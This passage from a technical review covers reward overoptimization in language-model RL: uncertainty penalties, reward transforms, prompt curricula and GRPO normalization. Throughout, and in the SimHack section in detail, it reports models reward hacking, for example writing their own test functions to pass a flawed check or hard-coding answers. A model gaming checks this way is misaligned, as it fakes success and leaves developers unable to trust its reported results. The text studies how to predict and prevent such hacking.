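To test the idea, Dai and colleagues paired responses sampled during ordinary PPO with the initial model's responses to the same prompts, and checked whether the proxy and gold reward models gave the same response the higher score. The models agreed on 75.9% of pairs with only supported tokens, but on 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. Two repetitions gave smaller gaps, of 9 and 16 points. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference, because unsupported responses became more common as training went on, and by then PPO had also been selecting responses that the proxy overrated.

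With proxies of three sizes, the gold reward kept rising under the new method and ended higher than with ordinary PPO, a KL penalty or ensembles. It also avoided overoptimization at KL divergences where the gold reward had already begun to fall in runs with a KL penalty. This is good evidence that distance from the reference policy is a poor guide to where a reward model fails. The method helps less when the prompt is unlike the reward model's data, because there may then be no response that the data covers.

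A cheaper measure of familiarity uses the reward model's last layer, which represents a prompt and response as a vector e and turns it into a score with a weighted sum. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, calculate the uncertainty as

U = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where M is the sum of e eᵀ over the training responses plus a small constant on the diagonal, and b sets the scale. If 9,999 training vectors of length 1 point in one direction, 99 point in a perpendicular direction and the constant is 1, the uncertainty is ten times as large in the second direction.

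Zhang and colleagues also argue that subtracting each response's uncertainty separately is too pessimistic, because it assumes every score is wrong in the worst possible way at once. If the reward model gives too much weight to length, it overrates long answers and underrates short ones, so that error can't inflate both scores. Their method instead finds the single set of last-layer weights, within a plausible range, that is worst for the policy as a whole.

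### Flattening high scores

Caution doesn't require an estimate of uncertainty for each response. Shen and colleagues found more reward hacking at high scores, which suggests giving less weight to differences between responses that already score well. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, do this by replacing the reward r with

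u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the score of a response to the same prompt that counts as good enough. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a labeler would prefer y to that response. At β = 1, the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective therefore weights each response's reference probability by the probability that it is good.

For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set r_ref at the 85th percentile of the initial model's scores on the prompt. They sampled 64 responses per prompt and trained models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores, then calculated the percentile by assuming the scores were normally distributed. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference.

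The slope of u shows how strongly training still responds to an increase in r:

du/dr = 1 − σ(r − r_ref) = σ(r_ref − r).

Near a given score, multiplying the reward by this slope has the same effect as dividing β by it. The local effective β is therefore

β(1 + exp(r − r_ref)).

This is 2β at the reference score, about 21β three units above it and only 1.05β three units below it.

In the paper's example, labelers would prefer one response to the reference with probability 99% and a second with probability 99.9%. At β = 1, optimizing the raw reward multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01. If the reference is already good, people would barely notice the difference between the responses, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

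The reference score has to vary by prompt. When Wang and colleagues set it to zero for every prompt, the results were worse than with the raw reward, because the Bradley-Terry loss leaves each prompt's overall reward level undetermined. Subtracting each prompt's reference score without flattening the reward made no difference.

In their PPO experiments, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every level of KL divergence, according to two separate evaluators. It needed a smaller β to reach the same KL divergence, because responses that already score well stop adding to the divergence, and more of it comes from prompts with room to improve. At similar KL divergences, the transformed reward produced fewer responses with very low scores, so it left fewer prompts unimproved.

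Training on the transformed reward also produced fewer responses with very high scores, but any transformation that flattens high scores should do that, whether or not the scores are wrong. Two known shortcuts are better evidence about reward hacking. Models trained on the raw reward increasingly wrote helpful answers as lists and responded to sensitive questions by recommending a doctor, lawyer or other professional. Both patterns were much less common with the transformed reward.

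*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes Preference as Reward, which uses σ(r − r_ref) as the reward, without the logarithm. The references are ordinary responses from the initial model. The reward is averaged over up to ten of them, although one works about as well. Its slope is σ(r − r_ref)(1 − σ(r − r_ref)), which falls as r moves away from r_ref in either direction. The table compares the local effective β, expressed as a multiple of β.

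| Score relative to the reference | Log-sigmoid | Preference as Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 below | 1.05 | 22 |
| Equal | 2 | 4 |
| 3 above | 21 | 22 |

The log-sigmoid reward keeps pushing the model away from very bad responses, while Preference as Reward hardly distinguishes between them.

Fu and colleagues compared several reward transformations by training a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO. After one epoch, its length-controlled win rate against the initial model was 0.1% with the raw reward, 47.6% with the log-sigmoid reward and 70.8% with Preference as Reward. Simply rescaling the reward by its running minimum and maximum gave 67.0%.

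The last result suggests that much of the gain came from a stronger penalty on all prompts. Dividing every reward by the same range has the same effect as multiplying β by that range. Preference as Reward makes the effective β at least four times as large everywhere, and these experiments used a very small β of 0.005. In another test with the raw reward, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. The shape of the transformation seemed to matter more in longer training. During a second epoch, the win rate fell with simple rescaling but held up with Preference as Reward.

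Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is to make the choice of when to stop less critical. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, and one 4-billion-parameter model did slightly better with the raw reward (a win rate of 84%, against 81% with their method). They suspect the method helps mostly by stabilizing PPO's second network, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation may also reduce the benefit, because it magnifies the small differences that remain between flattened rewards.

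### Which errors these methods can find

Familiarity is a useful but rough guide to whether a score is right. If half of the pairs in the main test by Dai and colleagues had contained unsupported tokens, avoiding those pairs would have removed about 63% of the proxy's mistakes. But the proxy would have judged 58% of the avoided pairs correctly. The accuracy figures also pool all prompts, so they don't show whether the mistakes were concentrated on particular prompts. A developer would need to know that to set a penalty for each prompt.

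Zhang and colleagues report that their uncertainty measure tracked the gap between proxy and true reward in a synthetic test. But their matrix M depends on which responses are in the training data, not on how people labeled them. If labelers preferred flattering answers in thousands of comparisons, new flattering answers would resemble the training data and get a low uncertainty. Ensembles and behavior-supported regularization can also detect that a reward model has too little data for a prompt, but not that the labels were consistently wrong.

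Flattening high scores can limit the damage from such errors without identifying them. Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's preference score, σ(r − r_ref), with the win rate according to a language-model judge. The two rose together at first, but the relationship weakened above a score of about 0.8. At that score, the log-sigmoid formula would make the effective β five times as large. But flattening treats all high scores alike, so it also slows progress on prompts where a high score is deserved.

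### The cost of caution

A cautious penalty does the most harm where the best answer is unusual. Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent but unusual answer 5% of the time, and the reward model correctly scores it one point above the rest. With β at 0.25, training would raise the answer's share to 74%. If an uncertainty estimate quadrupled β because the answer was unfamiliar, the share would reach only 13%. Using the lowest score in an ensemble carries a similar risk, since one member's mistakenly low score is enough to limit how much training favors a good answer. Coste and colleagues note that this method can reduce performance.

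Behavior-supported regularization could penalize original writing especially heavily, because a striking image or an invented name may use very improbable tokens. If unsupported tokens made up 0.1% of good writing, about 26% of good 300-token responses would contain at least one. PPO would learn to avoid those tokens even if the reward model could score the whole response accurately.

Some uncertainty also reflects differences in taste. When Banerjee and colleagues used language models as judges, they told the judges to rate the aesthetic value of a text and widen the interval if people were likely to disagree. A variance-weighted penalty would then hold the model being trained closest to the reference policy on the most divisive writing, even if most readers would welcome the change.

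The log-sigmoid reward can be stricter on hard prompts than its emphasis on poor responses suggests. Suppose every correct answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores 0. If the solve rate is 90%, the method of Wang and colleagues sets the reference at about 3.6, and the gap between correct and wrong answers shrinks only from 3 to 2.6. If the solve rate is 5%, the reference is about 0.8, and the gap shrinks to 1.1. A correct answer on the hard prompt scores far above the initial model's usual answer, so the transformation removes most of its advantage.

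## Choosing and ordering the training prompts

Developers can also vary optimization pressure between prompts without changing β or the reward, by choosing which prompts to train on, how often and in what order. Pre-PPO did this by leaving out high-scoring prompts. In a reasoning run with no KL penalty, choosing prompts is one of the few remaining ways to control how the pressure is divided.

### Why frequency matters at a fixed β

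*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trains one model on several tasks by maximizing a weighted sum, in which each task's weight multiplies both its reward and its KL penalty. If every prompt had its own policy, doubling a prompt's weight would make its policy reach the optimum sooner but would not change the optimum, because the reward and the penalty would still balance at the same point.

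Suppose that each visit to a prompt multiplies every response's probability by exp(η(r − β log(π/π_ref))) and rescales, where η is the step size. If the rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the KL divergence after n visits is

KL = (s²/(2β²)) · (1 − (1 − ηβ)ⁿ)².

With s = 1, β = 0.5 and η = 0.002, this is 0.018 nats after 100 visits and 0.066 after 200, so doubling the visits almost quadruples the divergence. It is 1.97 nats after 5,000 visits and 2.00 after 10,000, because the policy has nearly reached its optimum. Most runs with a weak penalty stop long before that point, so how often a prompt appears greatly affects its divergence. In a real network, frequency also affects the optimum, because all prompts share the same parameters and the frequent ones carry more weight.

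The task weights a developer sets can differ from the ones training applies. Suppose two tasks each supply half the prompts in GRPO training, but all responses to the same prompt get identical rewards on 80% of the first task's prompts and 20% of the second's. Those prompts produce no reward gradient, so the first task supplies only a fifth of the prompts that produce one. Ramesh and colleagues correct for this by sampling more prompts from tasks where identical rewards are common.

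### Filtering by solve rate

The most common selection rule removes such prompts. *DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which generates responses to extra prompts and keeps a prompt only if

0 < k < G,

where G is the number of responses in the group and k is the number that are correct. With this filter, training reached the same performance faster.

The chance that the filter drops a prompt with solve rate p is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of G = 16, this is 85% at a solve rate of 1% or 99%, 44% at 5% or 95%, and almost zero at 50%. The dropped groups would have contributed no reward gradient, so GRPO is biased towards prompts of middling difficulty even without the filter. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises the filter for this bias and instead generates more responses for hard prompts. With the filter, every place in the batch goes to a prompt that contributes a reward gradient. If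 the run has a KL penalty, the filter also removes the pull towards the reference policy on the dropped prompts.

Generating the extra responses is expensive. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports up to three to nine times as many samples per batch.

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested narrower bands in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 16 responses per prompt and measured average accuracy on five benchmarks.

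| Solve rates kept | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
| Above 0%, below 100% | 27.3 |
| 10–90% | 28.4 |
| 20–80% | 29.8 |
| 30–70% | 30.1 |
| 40–60% | 29.9 |

The 40–60% band passed ordinary GRPO's best validation score in less than half the steps. But it needed so many extra responses to fill each batch that training could take longer overall. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the 30–70% band raised the average from 39.6% to 41.8%.

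Some of these differences may be due to chance. Dropping only the prompts the model always solved lowered the average to 24.2%, and dropping only those it never solved lowered it to 24.9%, but dropping both raised it to 27.3%. Neither kind produces a reward gradient, so there is no obvious reason why removing either kind alone should hurt and removing both should help. The steady rise from the widest band to the 30–70% band is more convincing than any single comparison.

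Bae and colleagues justify the middle band with a claim about KL divergence. They state that KL(π_ref ‖ π\*), which measures the distance to the ideal policy in the opposite direction from the usual penalty, is at least

p(1 − p) / (2β²),

and this is largest at a solve rate of 50%. The bound fails at p = 0.5 and β = 1, where the exact divergence is 0.120 and the formula gives 0.125. It works as an approximation when the penalty is strong. At β = 0.1, the exact divergence peaks at a solve rate of about 10%, so with a weak penalty this argument would favour much harder prompts.

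### Sampling by variance, regret and progress

A better argument for middling solve rates is based on the size of a single update. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, prove under simplifying assumptions that the squared length of the policy gradient is at most a constant times the variance of the reward. For right-or-wrong rewards, that variance is p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate. The bound for a prompt with a solve rate of 2% or 98% is therefore about a thirteenth of the bound at 50%. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, removes the variance from the bound.

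LILO draws four times as many candidate prompts as it needs, samples eight answers to each, and trains on the quarter with the highest estimated p(1 − p). On two mathematics datasets, it matched PPO's best accuracy in 1.9 and 2.5 times fewer steps, and VinePPO's in 3.2 and 3.3 times fewer. VinePPO is a PPO variant that estimates values from extra samples. With GRPO, LILO needed 1.5 times fewer steps. Final accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.7 points. The extra sampling lengthened a PPO step from 220 to 280 seconds, so taking 2.5 times fewer steps cut training time by about half.

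Several other methods also favour prompts with a solve rate near 50%. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) favours categories of problems with a high average absolute advantage, which peaks at a 50% solve rate when rewards are right-or-wrong. *DUMP* (2025) applies this measure to whole data sources and adds a bonus for sources it has sampled little. FG-ExPO uses a bell-shaped sampling rule centred on 50%. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) points out that methods that select by solve rate or reward variance have mostly assumed right-or-wrong rewards that a program can check.

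When rewards are normally distributed, using a single β for all prompts already moves the policy furthest on the prompts with the highest reward variance. Sampling prompts by variance trains the policy on those prompts more often, which makes optimization pressure less even.

Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, favour harder problems. Their method generates new puzzles during training and scores each one by its regret,

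1[s ≥ 1] − s/n,

where s of n responses are correct and the first term is 1 if any response is correct and 0 otherwise. With 16 responses, one success gives a regret of 0.94 and eight give 0.5. Expected regret peaks at a solve rate of about 17%. The method averages regret over puzzles with the same settings, such as the size of the numbers, and prefers settings with high regret or that it hasn't tried recently. After long training on a task called DICE, it scored 71.8, compared with 33.3 for the baselines. The ability to generate new problems probably explains part of this gap, because a fixed set runs out of problems that the model hasn't mastered.

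Learning progress can also serve as the signal. Ramesh and colleagues score each task by

I + λJ,

where J is its current reward, I is its latest improvement and λ sets the balance between them. Tasks with lower scores gain weight, so training shifts towards those that are doing badly and have stopped improving. When the researchers used reward alone, nearly all the weight went to whichever task was currently worst. On three tasks, the full method brought the worst task to 50% accuracy in half as many steps.

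Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, resample the most useful questions in each batch, judged by the error rate and the model's confidence. They also drop the KL penalty. With ordinary GRPO, they found that further training on solved questions mostly raised the model's confidence without improving its accuracy. By the end of training, its confidence was close to 100% on wrong answers as well as right ones. Optimization pressure on solved prompts therefore makes the model overconfident even when the checker is perfect, which is a reason to sample them less.

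### From easy prompts to hard ones

A curriculum changes the order of the prompts, and often their frequency as well. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, divide problems into K levels, numbered from 0 for the easiest to K − 1. Their cosine schedule samples level k in proportion to

α(K − 1 − k) + (1 − α)k, where α = ½(1 + cos(πt/T)),

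at step t of T. With four levels, the shares start at 50%, 33%, 17% and 0%, become equal halfway through, and end in reverse order. A second schedule uses a bell curve that moves up the levels, in proportion to

exp(−(x − k)² / (2σ²)), where x = (K − 1)(t/T)^c.

A small σ concentrates training on one level at a time. With an exponent c below 1, training moves on from the easy levels sooner. For example, when c = 0.5, the centre of the curve is halfway up the levels after a quarter of the run.

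Parashar and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, training in stages needs fewer samples than training directly on the hard task. They phase out the easiest problems because the model becomes more likely to give short answers that skip the reasoning. They call this reward hacking, but if the short answers to easy problems are correct, it is closer to overfitting.

The evidence that order improves accuracy is mixed. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) compared random order with easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules on arithmetic and logic problems with a known number of reasoning steps. Every schedule had the same number of updates. No schedule was consistently better than random order across models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters. On the longest arithmetic problems, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 28% with an easy-to-hard curriculum and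 27% without one. In coding, *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found that going from harder to easier problems could help the model keep exploring different solutions.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, changed the size of the updates instead of the order of the prompts. In the original GRPO, the absolute advantages in a group of G responses add up to 2G√(p(1 − p)), where p is the prompt's solve rate, so prompts with solve rates of 25% and 75% get equal weight. Dividing each advantage by 2√p changes the total to G√(1 − p), which favours hard prompts. Dividing by 2√(1 − p) gives G√p, which favours easy ones. In training on competition mathematics, the version favouring easy prompts improved fastest at first, and the version favouring hard ones did better later.

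They then combined the two versions, using the batch's average reward ω to set the balance. The total weight on a prompt becomes

G[ω√(1 − p) + (1 − ω)√p].

A prompt with a 10% solve rate gets about half the weight of one with a 90% solve rate when the average reward is 20%, and almost twice the weight when the average reward is 80%. Combined with a change that encouraged exploration, this weighting raised a 7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy from 76.5% to 78.3% on MATH and from 10.3% to 11.3% on AIME 2025.

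All these gains are in task performance, and none of the results measure how often reward hacking occurs. Faro and colleagues assume that rule-based rewards reduce hacking. That may be reasonable for mathematics with known answers, but it is unclear whether the same sampling rules would help a model find flaws in a weaker checker faster.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) measured repetition in creative writing as a sign of reward hacking, since models can exploit a judge that overlooks it. The repetition score was 7.5 with the paper's curriculum method, 11.5 for the original model and 13.6 for a model trained with an earlier method. But the curriculum method also compared responses in pairs, so the lower repetition may not come from the order of the prompts.

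### SimHack

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured hacking directly in *SimHack* and asked whether developers could predict its onset before a run. They collected 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode programming problems, with over 19.3 million responses from models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. A response earned 0.5 points if the code compiled and 3 more if it passed either the real tests or a flawed check.

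In 305 of the runs, the model could pass the flawed check by writing its own test function. In the other 20, it could pass by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt. Software classified every response as correct, hacking or other. A working solution still counted as hacking if it came with a test function that weakened the check. The researchers defined hacking onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses were hacks.

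The hack rate before training did not determine the onset. Some models that hacked more at first took longer to reach the threshold. Changing the prompt order, the learning rate or the number of responses per prompt could also shift the onset for the same model.

SimHack is a small simulator that replaces the language model with a table. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct, a hacking and another kind of response, which it estimates before training starts. Each simulated step works as follows:

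1. Take the prompts that the planned run would use at that step.
2. Draw responses to each prompt from its three probabilities.
3. Compare each response's reward with the others in its group, as GRPO does.
4. Update the log-odds of correct and hacking responses on every prompt, including those outside the batch.

The last step adds a smoothed version of

g = A·Δ + b

to the log-odds, where Δ is how far training has already shifted them. A strengthens or weakens existing shifts and b introduces new ones, and both depend on the batch. The researchers fit the parameters behind A and b to a few real runs. They then simulate a new training plan many times, which gives a range of possible onsets.

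In the main test, SimHack was fitted to ten runs of the smaller model and used to predict the onset for the larger one under eight other training plans, each with ten real runs for comparison. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the same plan. The simulator also ranked the plans well by onset, with a correlation of 0.85.

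Both methods had an error of exactly zero for one plan, which had a lower learning rate. When a run never reached the threshold, the researchers set the onset to its last step, so hacking probably seldom became dominant under this plan. Without this plan, SimHack still has the lower average error, at 12.9% compared with 26.9% for the other method.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva then used the simulator to choose four hand-designed curricula and tested them in real training against four baselines: random order, easy prompts first, prompts with the highest initial hack rates first, and those same prompts last. Onset came 96.6% later on average with the chosen curricula. The share of correct, honest answers before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms, so the delay didn't come from slower learning. All eight curricula used the same problems, which makes this the strongest evidence that changing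 the schedule without changing the reward can postpone hacking.

Sampling more responses per prompt could make reward hacking start at an earlier training step. If each response has a 0.1% chance of being a hack, a group of 16 contains at least one hack 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 does 6.2% of the time. Larger groups also use more responses per step, so hacking that starts at an earlier step may not start after fewer total responses.

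The runs included KL coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01, but the paper reports no comparison between them. It therefore doesn't show whether a stronger penalty delays hacking or works as well as a good curriculum.

### Easier training sets and easy-first order

Hacking began earlier with the easy-first curriculum than with many of the alternatives. Wong and colleagues found that hacking began later, and in fewer runs, on an easier training set, which has fewer hard prompts. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the easy-first order keeps all the hard prompts and moves them to the end.

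Suppose half the prompts have a solve rate of 80%, half have a solve rate of 10%, and the model hacks 1% of the time. A hack's advantage is then 0.19 on the easy prompts and 0.89 on the hard ones, for an average of 0.54 in a mixed batch. If three quarters of the prompts are easy, the average falls to about 0.37 throughout the run. If the prompts are split evenly but the easy ones come first, the advantage is 0.19 in the first half of the run and 0.89 in the second. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva suggest that correct answers are too rare during the hard stretch to compete with hacks. In a mixed batch, the easy prompts would keep reinforcing honest solutions.

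This explanation is plausible but untested, and the example shows a difficulty with it. Easy-first order should delay onset until the hard prompts arrive, because it reduces the early push towards hacking. Some of the effect may come from how onset is defined. If the model hacks on 60% of responses to hard prompts and 20% of responses to easy ones, its hack rate is 40% on an evenly mixed batch and 60% on a batch of hard prompts. With an onset threshold between those rates, the same model would be past onset in one schedule but not in the other. Measuring the hack rate on a fixed set of test prompts throughout training would avoid this problem.

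The comparison is also weaker than it seems, because the alternatives include the four curricula that the researchers selected for their late onset. The finding is a reason not to assume that easy-first order is safe, but it doesn't show that random order is safer. It also doesn't rule out the gradual shift towards harder prompts that Yu and colleagues recommend, since their method mixes easy and hard prompts in each batch and changes only their weights.

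### Hacks that spread between prompts

SimHack also estimates how strongly hacking on one prompt encourages it on others. It gives each prompt a sender vector U and a receiver vector V for each type of response. In simplified form, the new push towards hacking on prompt i is

b_i = V_i · (average of a·U_j over the responses in the batch),

where j is the prompt that a response answers and a is the response's reward relative to its group. If U_j and V_i point in similar directions, rewarding a hack on prompt j makes hacking on prompt i more likely. Short vectors keep the number of parameters manageable, since a separate value for every pair among 992 prompts would require almost a million.

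The researchers ranked prompts by how much their hacks affected others. One of the top three was a grid-colouring problem, for which the model returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for everything else. In the runs where models could hard-code answers, clear cases of hard-coding were initially much rarer than ordinary wrong code that happened to pass the examples. Hard-coding eventually dominated, so a developer who looked only for the most common failures before training would have missed it.

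These rankings are estimates from a fitted model. If two prompts often produce the same hack at the same time, the simulator may attribute it to the wrong one. The reported training runs tested the chosen curricula. Removing the highest-ranked prompts would test the rankings more directly, but the paper gives no separate result for this.

Hacks spread between prompts, which limits what a separate KL budget for each prompt can achieve. With 992 problems and 16 per step, a given problem appears about once every 62 steps. Its own reward and penalty coefficient affect only that update, and during the other 61 the model's behaviour on it changes only through training on other problems.

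If developers set budgets for groups of prompts instead, they should group prompts that share an exploit. Grouping by topic or difficulty may not do this, because the three top-ranked prompts came from unrelated programming problems and all they had in common was that the model took shortcuts on them. SimHack's sender and receiver vectors are one way to find these groups, but they require reference runs in which hacking has already occurred.

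## How adaptive schemes can amplify reward errors

The original GRPO varies optimization pressure by prompt, even when β is the same for every prompt and prompts are sampled at random. It divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so errors in the rewards also affect how strongly the model learns from those rewards. Several teams have compared training with and without this division, which makes it the best-measured case of an adaptive scheme amplifying reward errors.

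### Dividing by the standard deviation

Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the model earns a 1 with probability p. The rewards then have a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). In a large group, dividing by it multiplies the prompt's gradient by

1 / √(p(1−p)),

which is 2.0 at p = 0.5, 4.6 at p = 0.05 and 10 at p = 0.99. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain that GRPO therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average solve rate. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, drops the division to remove this difficulty bias.

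The extreme prompts still don't get the largest updates, because their solve rates change slowly. If each prompt has a single adjustable parameter, the update is proportional to √(p(1−p)) with the division and to p(1−p) without it. With the division, the update at p = 0.5 is about 5 times as large as at p = 0.99, compared with about 25 times without it.

Small groups weaken the effect further. In a group of eight right-or-wrong rewards, the smallest standard deviation above zero is 0.33, which occurs when one reward differs from the rest. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore multiplies advantages by at most 3.0, compared with 2.0 for an even split. Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems. With very large groups, problems with solve rates below 10% or above 90% contributed 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with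 it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

When only one response in a group is rewarded, or only one fails, the checker has often made a mistake. If it wrongly accepts one of eight responses and rejects the rest, that response has an advantage of 2.65 when advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, and 0.875 when they aren't. On a prompt that the model nearly always solves, the lone failure may be a correct answer in a format that the checker can't read. In a group of eight, its advantage is −2.65 with the division.

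With a learned reward, the standard deviation can be much smaller, so the multiplier can be much larger. Suppose eight responses are equally good, and their scores differ only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Dividing by 0.05 gives them advantages of around 1, as large as those on a prompt where real quality has a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is a fixed error in the reward model, the policy learns to prefer the overrated responses, which doesn't improve the true reward. With normally distributed scores and β = 0.5, the optimal policy is 2 nats from the reference policy on this prompt, compared with 0.005 nats without the division.

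If the noise is different each time, the updates have no consistent direction, but they still move the parameters around at random. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove a lower bound on this kind of noise. The expected squared error of a prompt's gradient estimate under GRPO is at least

(1/K) · (σ²/V) · S,

where K is the number of responses, σ² is the variance of the noise, V is the variance of the observed rewards, and S is the average squared length of the gradient of a response's log-probability. They describe this as noise growing in proportion to 1/V. But V includes the noise, so σ²/V can't exceed 1, and for independent noise it equals 1 minus the prompt's reliability. In the example above, it is 1 on the prompt with only noise and about 0.0025 on the prompt with real differences, a ratio of 400. Without the division, the bound would be the same for both prompts, if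 S is the same. The division doesn't change the ratio of signal to noise on either prompt, but it gives the noisy prompt far more influence on the shared parameters.

One benefit of dividing by the group's standard deviation is that it limits the effect of a large reward model error. If seven responses score 0 and one that exploits the reward model scores 10, its advantage is 8.75 without the division and 2.65 with it. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed 2.65, however extreme the score.

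### Training with and without the division

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the division with a learned reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 user prompts, sampling eight responses per prompt and scoring them with a Bradley-Terry reward model. They used GPT-4o to judge the results on AlpacaEval 2 and on creative-writing prompts from Arena-Hard.

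| | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | 48.7 | 52.6 |
| Creative writing, win rate (%) | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Semantically distinct responses per prompt | 2.08 | 2.28 |

In repeat comparisons with two modified rewards that also encouraged diversity, removing the division improved the AlpacaEval scores both times, but creative writing scores improved once and fell by 0.9 points once. In mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference. This pattern fits the noise explanation, but removing the division also changes the overall size of the updates relative to the KL penalty. The benchmark averages also don't show whether the gains came from prompts with little real difference between responses.

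Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever*, observed the amplification more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite search queries and documents, and estimated each reward from random combinations of rewritten queries and documents. The estimates had a variance of about 0.00001 (a standard deviation of about 0.003), which would normally be negligible. But when all the responses in a group deserved the same reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation turned this sampling error into full-sized advantages, and training failed.

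Their final method subtracts the group average without dividing, and it rebalances the advantages of queries, relevant documents and irrelevant documents. It raised a measure of ranking quality from 0.363 for the untrained model to 0.403, while no other version in the comparison exceeded 0.376. Without the rebalancing, the version with no division also did badly, so removing the division was necessary here but not sufficient.

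*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two groups of four images. One group scores 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 and the other 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369, yet both get the same advantages. The researchers trained two models on a mixture of two learned rewards and tested them on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects, colours and positions. For the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1 Dev, training with the per-prompt division lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.54, while the paper's method raised it to 0.67.

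GenEval wasn't part of the reward, so the drop is good evidence that training with the division damaged the larger model. It is weaker evidence that the division caused the damage, because the new method both divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch and shrinks small advantages relative to large ones. Also, on a smaller, older model, the per-prompt version improved the GenEval score from 0.42 to 0.51, close to the new method's 0.53.

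Liu, Li and colleagues also tried normalizing over the whole batch, and it failed. Their version subtracted the batch's average reward instead of each prompt's, so nearly all responses to easy prompts had positive advantages and nearly all responses to hard prompts had negative ones. This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' result, because they still subtracted each prompt's own average and used the batch only to set the scale.

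The division can also make a tiny bonus dominate training. Suppose the reward is the task reward plus ε·h, where h is an additional score, perhaps for making progress, and ε is very small. In a group where every attempt fails, the advantage is

ε(h − average of h) / (ε · standard deviation of h).

The ε cancels, so a bonus of at most 0.01 affects training as strongly as success on the task would. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied agents that rarely succeed at long tasks and found that the division alone determined whether training was catastrophic or benign.

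Removing the division can also do harm. *GDPO* (2026) trained models to use software tools, with separate rewards for correct calls and correct formatting. Averaged over five runs, removing the division from standard GRPO reduced the share of correctly formatted responses from 76.3% to zero and accuracy slightly, from 30.2% to 29.3%. Normalizing each reward separately worked better than either method, with 80.7% correct formatting and 32.8% accuracy.

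RAGEN-2 compared GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, with Dr. GRPO, which does not. On a navigation game with slippery ice, where outcomes are partly random, GRPO reached a peak success rate of 70.9% and Dr. GRPO only 23.2%. The two were within a percentage point of each other on the other three tasks. If dividing were simply bad when rewards are noisy, Dr. GRPO should have done better on the game. However, Dr. GRPO normally also drops a correction for response length, so the division may not explain the whole gap.

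### Faster convergence on the proxy reward

The usual argument for dividing by the standard deviation, as stated in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), is that it evens out the advantages across prompts and so makes training more stable. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise reason based on curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters change. It proves that the curvature of a prompt's expected reward is at most a constant times p(1−p). The gradient therefore changes slowly on prompts with little reward variance, so training can safely take larger steps on them, and dividing by the standard deviation does this automatically.

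Their convergence bound for GRPO is better than the bound without the division when the rewards on a prompt have an average standard deviation below 0.4. If every prompt had the same solve rate, that rate would have to be below 20% or above 80%. The proof assumes right-or-wrong rewards, one correct answer per prompt, exact gradients and a simplified log-linear policy. It also assumes the gradients of different prompts are orthogonal, so learning on one prompt doesn't interfere with learning on another.

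In real training, Ge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between reward variance and a measure of curvature. Gradients from different prompts were nearly orthogonal at first but became more similar during training. By step 300, the division had improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K by about 3 points on easier problems and 7 points on harder ones. It made no clear difference for a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems.

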